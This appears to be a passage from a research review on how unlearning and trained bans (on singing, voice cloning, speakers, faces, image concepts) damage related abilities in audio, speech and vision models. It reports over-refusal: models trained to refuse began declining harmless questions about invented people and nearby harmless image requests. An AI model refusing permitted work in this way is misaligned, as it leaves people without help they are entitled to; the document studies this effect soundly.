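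Ryu and Yanaka also found that training only the final part of Kimi-Audio, which turns its internal activity into words, raised the pitch score to just 57%, compared with at least 88% for volume. Pitch information reached the language model but became harder to recover in later layers. Freezing the encoder would not stop training on a ban from altering those layers.

Fine-tuning a model on a task unrelated to music can lower its music scores. In *Encode Once, Decode Never* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni to say when words occur in speech recordings. Its score on MMAU's music questions fell from 61.2% to 56.9%, a bigger drop than on speech (64.1% to 61.4%) or other sounds (64.7% to 63.9%). The researchers call the overall decline modest. But a developer who saw music scores drop by four points after training a model not to sing might blame the singing ban, when almost any narrow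 fine-tuning could have caused a similar drop.

*Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which OpenAI's Whisper completely failed to transcribe Chinese after researchers fine-tuned it to translate rare words. The model may have lost the skill, or it may have started translating whatever it heard. It regained much of its transcription performance when the researchers combined the weight changes for translation more selectively with the original weights, which suggests that the model could do both tasks.

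Skills that rely on listening may be comparatively robust. In *When the Same Musical Knowledge Forgets Differently*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked four voice models about the genre, instruments and mood of pieces of music, giving them either a recording or a written description. They then trained the models on wrong answers, equally for both kinds of question. The models forgot more of the answers they had given from descriptions than from recordings. The same gap appeared when the models were instead trained on correct answers to a different task, recognising emotions. But mood and genre are broad categories, and a model could still recognise them after losing the precision it needs to compare two notes.

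### Why reinforcement learning may do less damage

How a developer trains a ban may matter as much as which weights the training changes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate replies that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a small Qwen text model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model both ways. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the models' older abilities much better.

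The best predictor of how much a model forgot was how far its outputs on the new task had moved from its original ones. This was measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. In a small image-recognition experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. In the language models it explained 71%. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, which fits the formula, because the harm depends on the direction of a change as well as its size.

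A singing ban shows why reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ. Suppose a model asked to sing does so 90% of the time, offers to discuss the song 8% of the time and declines 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any reply without singing tends to keep the other replies in their original proportions, so the model ends up offering to discuss the song 80% of the time and declining 20% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals alone pushes it towards declining every time. Both outcomes obey the ban, but fine-tuning on refusals moves the model further from its original behaviour. The KL divergence of the new replies from the old is ln(1 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 2.3 with reinforcement learning and ln(1 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 3.9 if the model always declines.

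Supervised fine-tuning can also limit forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image-recognition experiment, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the set of correct answers closest to the model's original behaviour. A developer could therefore collect replies in which the model happens not to sing and fine-tune on those. In refusal experiments by López-Ávila and colleagues, training on a model's own checked answers similarly led to fewer wrong refusals than training on answers from outside. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its simple mathematical model, when training examples share a particular style, learning that style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers, even if every example is correct.

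A larger KL divergence does not always mean more forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues cannot yet explain why the two are related. They also measured forgetting with broad tests of abilities unrelated to the new task. Pitch hearing is closely related to singing, so it might suffer more than the average ability in those tests.

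If the rule extends to voice models, how much a ban weakens related skills depends partly on how often the model breaks the ban before training. For a model that sings in only 1% of its replies to requests for singing, the smallest shift needed to stop it is ln(1 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.01, compared with 2.3 for the model that sings 90% of the time. GPT-Live already complied with the rules on voice cloning before its safety training, so a ban on cloning could have needed only a slight change, while teaching a model that usually sings to stop would need a much larger one.

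## What removing a speaker's voice does to a speech synthesiser

A speech synthesiser turns text into speech. A zero-shot synthesiser can use a recording only a few seconds long to imitate a voice that was not in its training data. Several research groups have tried to remove particular people's voices from such synthesisers and measured the effects. These experiments are the closest published counterpart to a ban on mimicry.

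Speaker unlearning does not exactly match the restriction on GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not want the model to copy any user's voice, whereas unlearning removes a few voices and tries to preserve accurate copies of all the others. But a synthesiser has to encode what is distinctive about a voice to copy it from a sample, so if the other copies stay good, the network must still encode voices well. If they get worse, the problem could be in either encoding the sample or producing the speech.

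### Training Voicebox to ignore ten voices

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained their own copy of Voicebox, a synthesiser that Meta introduced in 2023, on 50,000 hours of English speech from about 7,000 people. During training, Voicebox receives a recording with a section hidden and learns to fill the gap using the transcript and the remaining sound. To fill it convincingly, it has to match the speaker's voice. To clone a voice, a user supplies a three-second sample as the remaining sound and new text for the gap.

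Voicebox builds the missing speech by gradually transforming random noise. If it receives text but no sample, the voice depends on the noise, so each attempt produces a different speaker. The researchers used this to remove the voices of ten randomly chosen people, each with about 20 minutes of recordings.

Their main method, teacher-guided unlearning, starts with two identical copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, receives only a text and reads it in a random voice. The other receives the same text with a sample from one of the ten speakers and learns to reproduce the teacher's speech, and therefore to ignore the sample. The researchers mix in ordinary training on other speakers to preserve the model's ability to copy their voices.

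A simpler method, sample-guided unlearning, joins a recording of a removed speaker to a recording of someone else, then hides the second recording and trains the model to fill it in. The model has sound on only one side of the gap, and the two speakers may differ in tempo and rhythm, so the model learns less about natural speech from these examples.

Both methods are designed to produce a random voice because a consistent disguise would be easy to undo. If the model always raised a removed speaker's pitch, for example, anyone could lower it again.

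### Word errors and similarity

Kim and colleagues used a speech recogniser to count wrong words in the output and a speaker-recognition model to score how closely each voice matched its sample. The similarity score averaged 0.66 for two real recordings of the same person and 0.09 for recordings of different people. The retained speakers in the test were not in Voicebox's training data.

| Method | Word errors, retained | Similarity, retained | Word errors, removed | Similarity, removed |
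|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1% | 0.649 | 2.1% | 0.708 |
| Retraining without the ten speakers | 2.3% | 0.643 | 2.2% | 0.687 |
| Further training on other speakers | 2.2% | 0.658 | 2.3% | 0.675 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.1% | 0.437 | 5.0% | 0.402 |
| Divergence from the original | 5.2% | 0.408 | 47.2% | 0.179 |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 2.6% | 0.523 | 2.5% | 0.194 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 2.5% | 0.631 | 2.4% | 0.169 |

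Retraining from scratch without the ten speakers hardly reduced the model's ability to imitate them, because a zero-shot synthesiser can copy voices that were not in its training data. Deleting a person's recordings alone therefore cannot stop such a model from imitating them.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the model worse on the removed speakers' recordings. It made the model worse at copying all speakers, not only the removed ones. The divergence method pushes the model's output for removed speakers away from the original model's output, while keeping its output for other speakers close to the original. For the removed speakers, the new output was closer to noise than to a different voice. Kim and colleagues suggest that voice and words are too entangled in the model for this method to separate them.

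Teacher-guided unlearning reduced the removed speakers' similarity scores to a level typical of unrelated speakers, while retained speakers' scores fell by only 0.018. On a scale from 1 to 5, similarity ratings from 25 listeners fell from 4.44 to 1.28 for removed speakers and rose slightly, from 4.47 to 4.67, for retained ones. The listeners were also instructed to consider speaking style, recording conditions and background noise, so their ratings do not measure voice similarity alone.

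The researchers also introduced a score called spk-ZRF, short for speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting, to check that the replacement voices were random. For each text, they compared the unlearned model's speech, made with a sample, with the original model's speech, made without one. A speaker-recognition model described each voice as a list of numbers, which they converted into proportions that add up to 1. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of proportions match and grows as they differ:

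spk-ZRF = 1 − average JSD.

A score near 1 is meant to show that voices are as random as those the original model produces without a sample. Teacher-guided unlearning raised the score for removed speakers from 0.846 to 0.871 and left it at 0.857 for retained ones. But the original model scored 0.846 while copying the ten speakers closely, so a high score alone does not show that a voice has been removed. The formula also compares voices in pairs and ignores how much they vary. A model that always fell back on one average-sounding voice could therefore score well, although the researchers designed the score to catch such fixed behaviour.

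Voicebox also did slightly worse on two other tasks after teacher-guided unlearning. It can repair a noisy recording by regenerating the damaged part, but the similarity of the repaired speech to the speaker fell from 0.666 to 0.641. Speech it generated without a sample matched the range of real speech slightly less well. Kim and colleagues attribute both declines to unlearning.

### Voices that resemble a removed one

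An average over all retained speakers could hide harm to those who sound like a removed speaker. To check, Kim and colleagues selected retained speakers' recordings that scored above 0.40 for similarity to a removed speaker's recording. The table shows how much similarity the synthesiser's copies of these voices lost after the removal, compared with the original model's copies.

| Method | Loss, all retained speakers | Loss, resembling voices |
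|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.126 | 0.226 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.212 | 0.244 |
| Divergence from the original | 0.241 | 0.321 |

Teacher-guided unlearning did no extra harm to voices resembling the removed one, but with the sample-guided method those voices lost nearly twice as much as the average. This is direct evidence that removing one ability can do the most harm to the abilities closest to it, and that the choice of method can prevent this.

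Across all the retained recordings, the model trained with teacher-guided unlearning tended to copy a voice slightly better the more it resembled a removed speaker's (a correlation of 0.14). If the model had been confusing retained speakers with removed ones, the correlation should have been negative. However, a similarity score of 0.40 is still well below that of most pairs of recordings from the same person, so the test may include few voices that are hard to tell apart. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could restrict others who sound similar.

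The harm may grow with the number of voices removed. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) adapted the teacher-guided method to another synthesiser, StyleTTS2. Retained speakers' similarity scores fell from 0.87 to 0.85 after the removal of one speaker, 0.81 after 15 and 0.79 after 100. These scores are not comparable with those for Voicebox because they come from a different speaker-recognition model. Removing 100 speakers also largely failed, leaving the removed voices' similarity at 0.78. The researchers blame crowding, because pushing the output away from one removed voice can push it towards another.

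Another method left the synthesiser's weights unchanged and filtered its output. The filter compared each sample with recordings of the removed speakers and replaced any that was too similar with a sample from someone else. With one removed speaker, this lowered the similarity score for retained speakers from 0.87 to 0.63, the same as for the removed speaker, probably because the filter misidentified most retained speakers as the removed one. A filter that always had the speaker's correct identity left the retained score at 0.87. So a ban can degrade similar voices even when the model is unchanged.

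### Is the voice lost or only hidden?

Teacher-guided unlearning may be more like a trained refusal than deletion. Given a sample of a removed speaker, the unlearned Voicebox speaks in a random voice, but it copies a similar-sounding stranger accurately. To do both, it must still distinguish the two speakers by their samples. This kind of ban would therefore depend on the model's perception of voices instead of destroying it, although nobody has looked inside the network to confirm this.

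The way removed voices return supports this interpretation. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) removed five speakers from Voicebox one at a time, as a company would if requests arrived over several months. With earlier methods, removing each new speaker brought back those removed before. The new training did not include their recordings, but training to preserve voice copying in general was enough to restore their voices. The researchers' method restricts each update to the weights most relevant to the current speaker and uses projection to avoid undoing earlier removals. It kept all five speakers below 0.18.

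In the 2025 study, Kim and colleagues deliberately tried to recover the removed voices, but the results are harder to interpret. They trained the unlearned model on the ten removed speakers again. With 15 minutes of speech from each, the speakers' similarity rose to 0.735, but many synthesisers could learn a new voice from that much speech. With one minute each, it stayed at 0.162, but retained speakers' similarity also fell, from 0.631 to 0.226. The retraining had damaged the model's ability to copy anyone, so it could not have revealed whether a hidden ability to copy these ten remained.

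### Steering the voice at run time

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, suppress a voice without retraining. Their method, TruS, changes the internal activity of a synthesiser called F5-TTS while it generates speech. It first averages the activity for samples from 30 ordinary speakers. When a sample comes from someone who has opted out, TruS subtracts this average from the activity for that sample and scales the difference to length 1. The result, s, is a direction that represents what sets this speaker apart. TruS then replaces the activity x with

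x − 1.2(x·s)s.

A factor of 1 would remove exactly the part of the activity that lies along s. The factor of 1.2 leaves a fifth of that part pointing the opposite way. TruS makes this change only in layers where the speaker differs enough from the average, and only at generation steps where the difference is larger than usual for that layer.

For ten speakers from F5-TTS's training data, similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477, and word errors fell from 3.36% to 3.25%. For ten speakers outside that data, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488, but word errors rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. Lee and colleagues present the ability to block unseen speakers as an advance on teacher-guided unlearning. But Kim and colleagues had already used that method on one speaker outside Voicebox's training data and reduced similarity from 0.678 to 0.186.

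TruS leaves much of the voice in place. On F5-TTS, sample-guided unlearning reduced voice similarity to 0.106 for the speakers it was trained to remove, but it also reduced similarity for retained speakers from 0.678 to 0.290. Teacher-guided unlearning did much worse on F5-TTS than on Voicebox, leaving similarity at 0.510 for removed speakers and 0.549 for retained ones, so its mild side effects on Voicebox may not carry over to other synthesisers.

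Retained speakers get identical scores with and without TruS because the researchers apply it only to people who have opted out, so these scores do not measure side effects. In practice, the system must also recognise whose sample it has received. Lee and colleagues do not test what happens to people who sound like someone who has opted out, and the filter for StyleTTS2 shows how badly this kind of matching can fail.

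### The claim about prosody and emotion

Lee and colleagues say that TruS preserves attributes such as prosody and emotion, but they measured only emotion. They generated 30 utterances for each of ten speakers from a collection of acted emotional speech, and used a separate model to score how closely the emotion in the output matched the emotion in the sample. The score fell only slightly, from 0.732 to 0.723.

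However, F5-TTS copied these speakers poorly even without TruS, with a voice similarity of just 0.217. TruS lowered that to 0.131, less than half the reduction it made in the other tests. We cannot tell whether TruS would preserve emotion as well if it had to suppress a convincing copy. The researchers also do not report what score two recordings with unrelated emotions would get, so it is unclear how good 0.723 is. A synthesiser could also convey the right general emotion while stressing the wrong word or turning a question into a statement. The researchers did not compare pitch, stress and timing, which would be necessary to check for such errors.

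Kim and colleagues did not measure prosody separately either. Lertpetchpun and colleagues froze the parts of StyleTTS2 that predict rhythm and intonation, so their training could not have damaged them.

Even a perfect result would tell us only about how the synthesiser speaks. Nobody has tested whether a synthesiser that keeps its prosody after unlearning can still recognise prosody in a recording. Synthesisers do not answer questions, so a test would have to probe their internal activity.

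### Unlearning in models that listen

Research on speech recognition and audio understanding comes closer to measuring listening, but it has mostly examined words, speakers and facts. In their survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) describe audio unlearning as comparatively underexplored and cover methods for removing speakers, memorised transcripts and licensed music. The one audio-only benchmark in the survey's main table tests whether a model still understands what people are asking for after forgetting particular speakers.

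Removing a speaker from a speech recogniser can leave its transcription of other speakers just as accurate. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026), Ok, Han and colleagues trained a recogniser on 100 people and then tried to erase traces of five of them. The distinctive traces of training on those five emerged in the sixth layer, so the researchers pushed the representations of their voices apart there. Afterwards, a classifier trying to detect whether the five had been in the training data did no better than it did on a recogniser that had never been trained on them. The word error rate for the remaining speakers went from 7.75% to 7.60%.

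That small improvement may hide a loss. Unlearning included extra training on the remaining speakers, and the same amount of extra training without unlearning reduced errors on those speakers further, to 6.64%. The unlearned recogniser was about one percentage point worse than that version. A developer who measures a model only before and after a ban could miss such a loss, because ordinary training done alongside the unlearning can make up for it.

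Removing something a model is meant to recognise can do far more damage. In *Speech Unlearning*, Cheng and Amiri (2025) removed whole categories from models that identify spoken keywords or speakers. With the best of five methods, accuracy on the remaining training examples fell from 99.8% to 63.1% for keywords and from 87.3% to 52.7% for speakers. A later method, in *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026), removed the target almost completely while keeping accuracy on the remaining categories above 91%, so much of the earlier damage probably came from the methods. In 2025, Cheng and Amiri listed removing pitch, timbre and prosodic style as unexplored tasks.

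Emotion recognition is the tested skill closest to prosody. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) presents a method that removes the influence of chosen recordings from emotion recognisers without using the rest of the training data, and reports that it consistently outperforms other methods that also do without that data. But the researchers removed examples of the listening task, not the ability to produce a banned kind of sound.

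Suppressing one speaker can also make a model worse at transcribing others, particularly when they talk at the same time. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (Su, Yan and Le, 2026) describes a system that lets people in a meeting opt out of transcription. It leaves the speech model's weights unchanged but weakens the information the model receives about words whenever an opted-out person seems to be talking. In Mandarin meetings, the error rate for everyone else rose only from 49.1% to 51.4% overall. It hardly changed in segments without an opted-out speaker, but rose from 56.9% to 65.5% where the two groups talked over each other.

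*Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (Liu, 2026) describes the experiment most like a ban on a voice model. Liu taught Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni private facts, such as phone numbers, and harmless facts, such as hobbies, about roughly 800 invented people, then tried to remove the private ones. Training the model to refuse questions about private facts reduced correct answers to them from 19.5% to 1.5%. Correct answers about harmless facts also fell, from 63.1% to 36.1%, because the model began refusing those questions too. Gradient ascent, which led to wrong answers instead of refusals, reduced correct answers to 0.7% for private facts and 48.9% for harmless ones.

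The model's general listening ability barely declined. It answered 61.9% of AirBench questions correctly at first, 63.9% after the refusal training and 60.2% after gradient ascent. The largest drop, from 61.2% to 57.4%, followed prolonged gradient ascent on a version of the model that had memorised the facts more thoroughly. But Liu trained only 0.14% of the model's weights and left nearly all of the speech encoder frozen, which limited how much listening could deteriorate. Liu also reported a single AirBench score, with no separate result for pitch or prosody, so a loss in either could have gone unnoticed.

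## What removing a visual concept does to similar concepts

Image experiments provide the most direct measurements of how damage depends on similarity, because researchers can remove one face or animal from a model and then test each similar one separately. Some of these experiments use models that answer questions about pictures, and others use models that generate them. Researchers call whatever they remove a concept, whether it is a person, a kind of object or an art style.

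### Gradient ascent and the retain set

An unlearning experiment usually starts with two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as photographs of one politician with the question "Who is this?" The retain set contains what the model should keep.

Gradient ascent, the backward training that made Voicebox worse at copying all speakers, uses only the forget set. Let f be the gradient of the model's loss on that set, and n the gradient of the loss on a similar concept. A backward step of size h changes the similar concept's loss by about

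+h(n·f).

This is the earlier formula for how a ban affects a neighbouring skill, with the sign reversed. If learning to recognise one politician also helped the model recognise others, n·f is positive, and removing its ability to recognise that politician partly removes its ability to recognise the others. For a concept that has nothing in common with the removed one, n·f is close to zero.

A retain set adds ordinary training steps on the examples to be kept. If r is the gradient of their loss, the change becomes h(n·f) − h(n·r), so the retain set protects a concept only to the extent that the same weight changes help both the concept and the retained examples. If n·f is 0.6, a retain set of other politicians with an n·r of 0.5 would cancel most of the damage, while a set of science questions with an n·r of 0.05 would cancel very little.

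*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference a retain set makes. Its benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and tests models on pictures they did not see during unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions about pictures by similar amounts for the concepts to be forgotten (from 88.8% to 67.8%) and those to be kept (from 86.7% to 64.8%). With a retain set, accuracy fell to 13.9% for the forgotten concepts and 56.7% for the retained ones. This was far more selective, but accuracy still fell by 30 percentage points on the concepts the retain set was meant to protect.

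### Who is forgotten when Trump is removed

In *AUVIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) separately removed each of eight concepts from LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They used gradient ascent without a retain set. Each concept had 30 images, and most or all of the concepts were famous people, though Hello Kitty also appears in the results. After each removal, they tested the resulting model on all eight concepts. The forgetting rate is the share of a concept's 30 images that the model no longer names correctly. The results form a grid, with a row for each removed concept and a column for each tested one.

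After the concept of Donald Trump was removed, the model recognised him in 3% of his pictures, down from 93%. Its recall also dropped sharply for similar figures, to 11% for Joe Biden and 23% for Boris Johnson. It still recognised Taylor Swift in most of her pictures, and its recognition of Hello Kitty was largely unaffected.

This is strong evidence that removing a concept does more damage to similar concepts, but it does not show which kind of similarity matters. Trump, Biden and Johnson are all older white men who have led governments, and they appear in the same kinds of news photographs and articles. Swift fits neither description. The model may have lost the features that distinguish the three men's faces, or only the link between those faces and their names. Asking it whether two photographs show the same person would help distinguish these possibilities, because the task does not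 require a name.

Chen and colleagues designed a method, also called AUVIC, to limit the damage. It alters the training images to trigger recognition of the target as strongly as possible, so that the model has to unlearn the concept in more than a few photographs. It also selects the public figures most similar to the target from a list and trains the model to keep recognising them. The researchers report state-of-the-art forgetting with minimal harm to other concepts.

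AUVIC measures similarity by how the model represents people's names, so it could fail to protect somebody who looks like the target but has little else in common with them. A developer protecting skills from a singing ban could make the same mistake by considering only obviously related concepts, such as "melody" and "karaoke". They could then overlook the ability to hear whether a sentence is a question, which may depend on the same representation of pitch as singing.

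### Overlap in image generators

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested 13 ways of removing a kind of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates pictures from text prompts, and compared the damage with how much the object's representation overlapped with others.

To measure how much horses overlap with similar animals, the researchers recorded the generator's internal activity halfway through drawing, using many prompts about horses and about the similar animals. Each prompt gives one point in a space with many dimensions. The entanglement score, κ, is the share of horse points that lie close to a point from a similar animal. Two points count as close if they are within the median distance between horse points. The score ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

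The neighbour preservation score measures how well a model can still generate concepts similar to the one removed. After removing horses, the researchers prompted the generator for donkeys, foals and other similar concepts, and used a separate image classifier to check whether the pictures showed them. The original model scores 100. The table shows the results for STEREO, one of the most thorough removal methods.

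| Removed concept | Entanglement | Preservation of its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 |

The generator retained fewer similar concepts when the removed concept was more entangled with them, but the relationship is uneven. Entanglement nearly triples from castle to cat, while preservation falls by only four points. Removing castles, the least entangled concept, still took away about two thirds of the generator's ability to draw fortresses, palaces and similar buildings. STEREO also lowered the average score for unrelated concepts to 70.8, so some of the damage was not due to similarity.

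The choice of neighbours also exaggerates the problem. The neighbours of "dog" include puppies and Labradors, and no method could remove dogs while keeping those. Mares, which are horses, account for 0.78 of the horse's entanglement score of 0.81. Donkeys are a fairer test, and STEREO visibly ruined its images of donkeys too.

The pattern also appeared in wider tests, but it was weaker. Wang and colleagues tested five more concepts, including snakes and cars, with four removal methods. Average preservation fell from 65.0 to 58.8 as entanglement rose from 0.37 to 0.83. On a newer generator, FLUX, a milder removal method reduced the preservation of neighbouring concepts to between 35.6 and 40.5, while unrelated concepts stayed above 95, but the researchers could not measure entanglement in FLUX. The entanglement score for "castle" was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in its successor,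 SDXL, so entanglement depends on the model as well as the concept.

Other researchers have found similar damage. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that removing koalas disturbed pictures of tree kangaroos. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes removing six art styles at once by averaging six separately trained changes. Accuracy on the remaining styles was 65.56%, compared with 98.80% outside the domain of styles. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to the averaging, but the damage was still largely confined to styles.

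*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that removing the English Springer, a dog breed, made the generator worse at drawing all closely related concepts. It also reports that the generator got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) whichever concept the researchers removed. Before any removal, the generator could draw each of these only about 60% of the time. A poorly learned concept may therefore be fragile even when it has little in common with the removed one. This matters for sound because several current voice models recognize pitch poorly.

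### Does stronger erasure have to cost more?

Wang and colleagues argue that thorough removal must damage overlapping concepts, whatever the method. Suppose a prompt reliably produces a horse, and that after the removal no prompt may produce one with a probability above ε. The argument assumes that this probability can change by at most L for each unit by which the generator's internal activity moves. Reducing it from about 1 to ε then requires a movement of at least (1 − ε)/L. Since a share κ of the horse's region also belongs to other concepts, their activity has to move too, by an average of at least

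κ(1 − ε)/L.

The bound is zero only if the concepts do not overlap or the removal achieves nothing. It also predicts that equally thorough removals move the neighbours' activity in proportion to κ. The measurements for STEREO fit this well. The score for dog is 3.3 times the score for castle, and removing dogs moved the neighbours' activity 3.4 times as far as removing castles did.

However, κ is the share of the horse's region that overlaps with other concepts, while the damage depends on how many of those concepts' prompts fall in the overlap. A large overlap could contain only a few donkey prompts, so the conclusion depends on a further assumption about how prompts are distributed. A donkey's representation can also shift without damage if it still produces a good picture of a donkey.

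The argument applies only to methods that change the model's internal activity. An output filter that blocks finished pictures of horses would not affect that activity when the model generates a donkey.

Comparing the methods shows how much of the damage is avoidable. Indirect prompts describe things associated with the removed concept, such as a jockey at a racetrack, without naming the concept itself. Before any removal, these prompts produced the concept 58.7% of the time. All figures in the table are averages over the five concepts.

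| Method | Removed when named | Still drawn from indirect prompts | Preservation of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0 |

No method removed more than 90% of the named requests while keeping preservation above 80, which supports a trade-off. But SLD blocked indirect prompts better than STEREO and preserved more than three times as much of the neighbouring concepts, so thorough removal did not require most of the damage STEREO caused. Nobody seems to have published a reply to this argument yet.

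### Losing the picture but keeping the facts

A model that can no longer answer questions about a photograph of Tokyo Tower may have forgotten the tower, or may only fail to recognise it. To tell which, Chew and colleagues asked questions both with a picture and in text that named the concept. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly.

| Method | Forgotten, from pictures | Forgotten, from text | Retained, from pictures | Retained, from text |
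|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.82 | 86.32 | 86.69 | 85.25 |
| RMU | 2.48 | 83.91 | 84.34 | 85.28 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 13.91 | 31.10 | 56.70 | 68.09 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 65.17 | 86.38 | 53.84 | 90.43 |

RMU pushes the model's internal activity on forget examples towards a random pattern while holding its activity on retain examples steady. It almost eliminated correct answers about pictures of the forgotten concepts but hardly affected answers to questions that named them. A single network can therefore lose its ability to recognize a concept in pictures while keeping most of its knowledge about it. Gradient ascent with a retain set damaged both abilities.

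A score of 2.48% is also suspiciously low for a multiple-choice test, because a model that did not recognise the pictures should score higher by guessing. RMU may have left the model unable to give a usable answer, in which case we can tell little from the score about whether it still recognised anything.

Training the model to say that it does not know is the closest of these methods to a trained refusal. After this training, its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about pictures of removed concepts fell from 82.61% to 7.83%, but it still answered 65.17% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The model had kept much of the skill, which showed when the possible answers were listed.

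After the same training, the model could evidently still recognise the retained concepts. Its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about them rose from 76.39% to 86.92%, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about their pictures fell by 33 points. The drop therefore reflects how the model handled multiple-choice questions, and anyone who tested only those would have wrongly reported that it had become worse at recognising the concepts.

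Chew and colleagues also found that knowledge added by fine-tuning disappeared much faster than knowledge from a model's initial training. They offer a mathematical explanation. A model can lose fine-tuned knowledge at no cost by returning to its earlier weights, but for older knowledge there may be no such version to return to. If d is how far the model's score on the target has to fall, the loss on retained concepts is at least

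μd²/(2K²) − εd/K.

K limits how fast the target's score can change as the weights move, μ measures how sharply retained skills deteriorate away from the original weights, and ε limits how much a small weight change could improve those skills. The result holds only when the first term is larger than the second, and the researchers acknowledge that it rests on a strong assumption about μ. Still, the result is a reason for caution about experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, as Liu did with private phone numbers in Qwen2.5-Omni. A voice model that learned to sing from large amounts of audio in its initial training could be harder to change without side effects than a model taught invented facts.

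### Unlearning in one modality and testing in another

A modality is a type of input or output, such as text, images or sound. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), researchers taught copies of Google's Gemma 3 the names of 100 invented people. Some copies learned from pictures and others from written descriptions. They then tried to remove the names using either pictures or descriptions.

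When a model unlearned people's names in the same modality in which it had learned them, its accuracy fell by a similar proportion for pictures and descriptions. When it unlearned them in the other modality, accuracy fell mostly in that other modality. For example, a model that had learned names from pictures and then unlearned them from descriptions became much worse at naming people from descriptions, but could still name them from pictures almost as well as before.

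Wen and colleagues found that gradient ascent was hard to control and damaged the model's performance, so they trained the models to give wrong names instead. The results may therefore partly show new associations covering up old ones. The experiment also tested arbitrary facts rather than perceptual skills. If the pattern does extend to sound, removing singing by training on written requests might leave a skill learned from recordings largely intact, while training on the recordings themselves could have a wider effect.

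A general tendency to refuse, learned in safety training, may transfer between modalities even when knowledge of a particular face does not. *MLLMEraser* (2025) describes an earlier study in which unlearning harmful content in text alone substantially reduced successful attacks on models that also accept images. This fits Foo and Lee's finding that voice models largely inherit their refusals from text.

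### Knowledge holes and an attempted repair

A model can do well on the retain set but fail at skills close to the removed material. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for such failures, which it calls knowledge holes. The researchers removed harmful answers about images from LLaVA-1.5, using school science questions as the retain set.

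The test requests were harmless but shared phrasing or structure with the removed answers. For example, if a harmful answer gave numbered steps or used a phrase such as "fill A with B", the matching request asked for a recipe with the same structure. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the quality of the replies from 1 to 10. MM-Vet is a general test of image understanding.

| Method | Harmful answers | MM-Vet score | Refusals of nearby harmless requests | Quality of replies to them |
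|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.00% | 23.80 | 1.25% | 7.17 |
| Refusal training | 5.43% | 23.39 | 32.50% | 3.96 |
| RMU | 0.00% | 25.32 | 2.92% | 1.47 |
| SPAR, the proposed repair | 0.00% | 25.38 | 2.17% | 7.07 |

After RMU, the model scored higher on the general test and rarely refused the harmless requests, but its replies to them were nearly worthless. Neither a general benchmark nor a count of refusals would have revealed this.

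The refusal training used here teaches a model to prefer refusals over the content it should forget. Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026), in *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, classify this method as a form of unlearning. Refusals explain only part of the decline that the training caused. Even if every refusal was given the lowest rating, 1, the other replies averaged no more than about 5.4, compared with 7.17 for the original model. Refusal training can therefore also lower the quality of the answers a model does give.

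Damage also occurred when forgetting mostly failed. Another method, KL-Min, reduced harmful answers only from 65% to 60.3% but lowered the quality of replies to similar harmless requests to 2.85.

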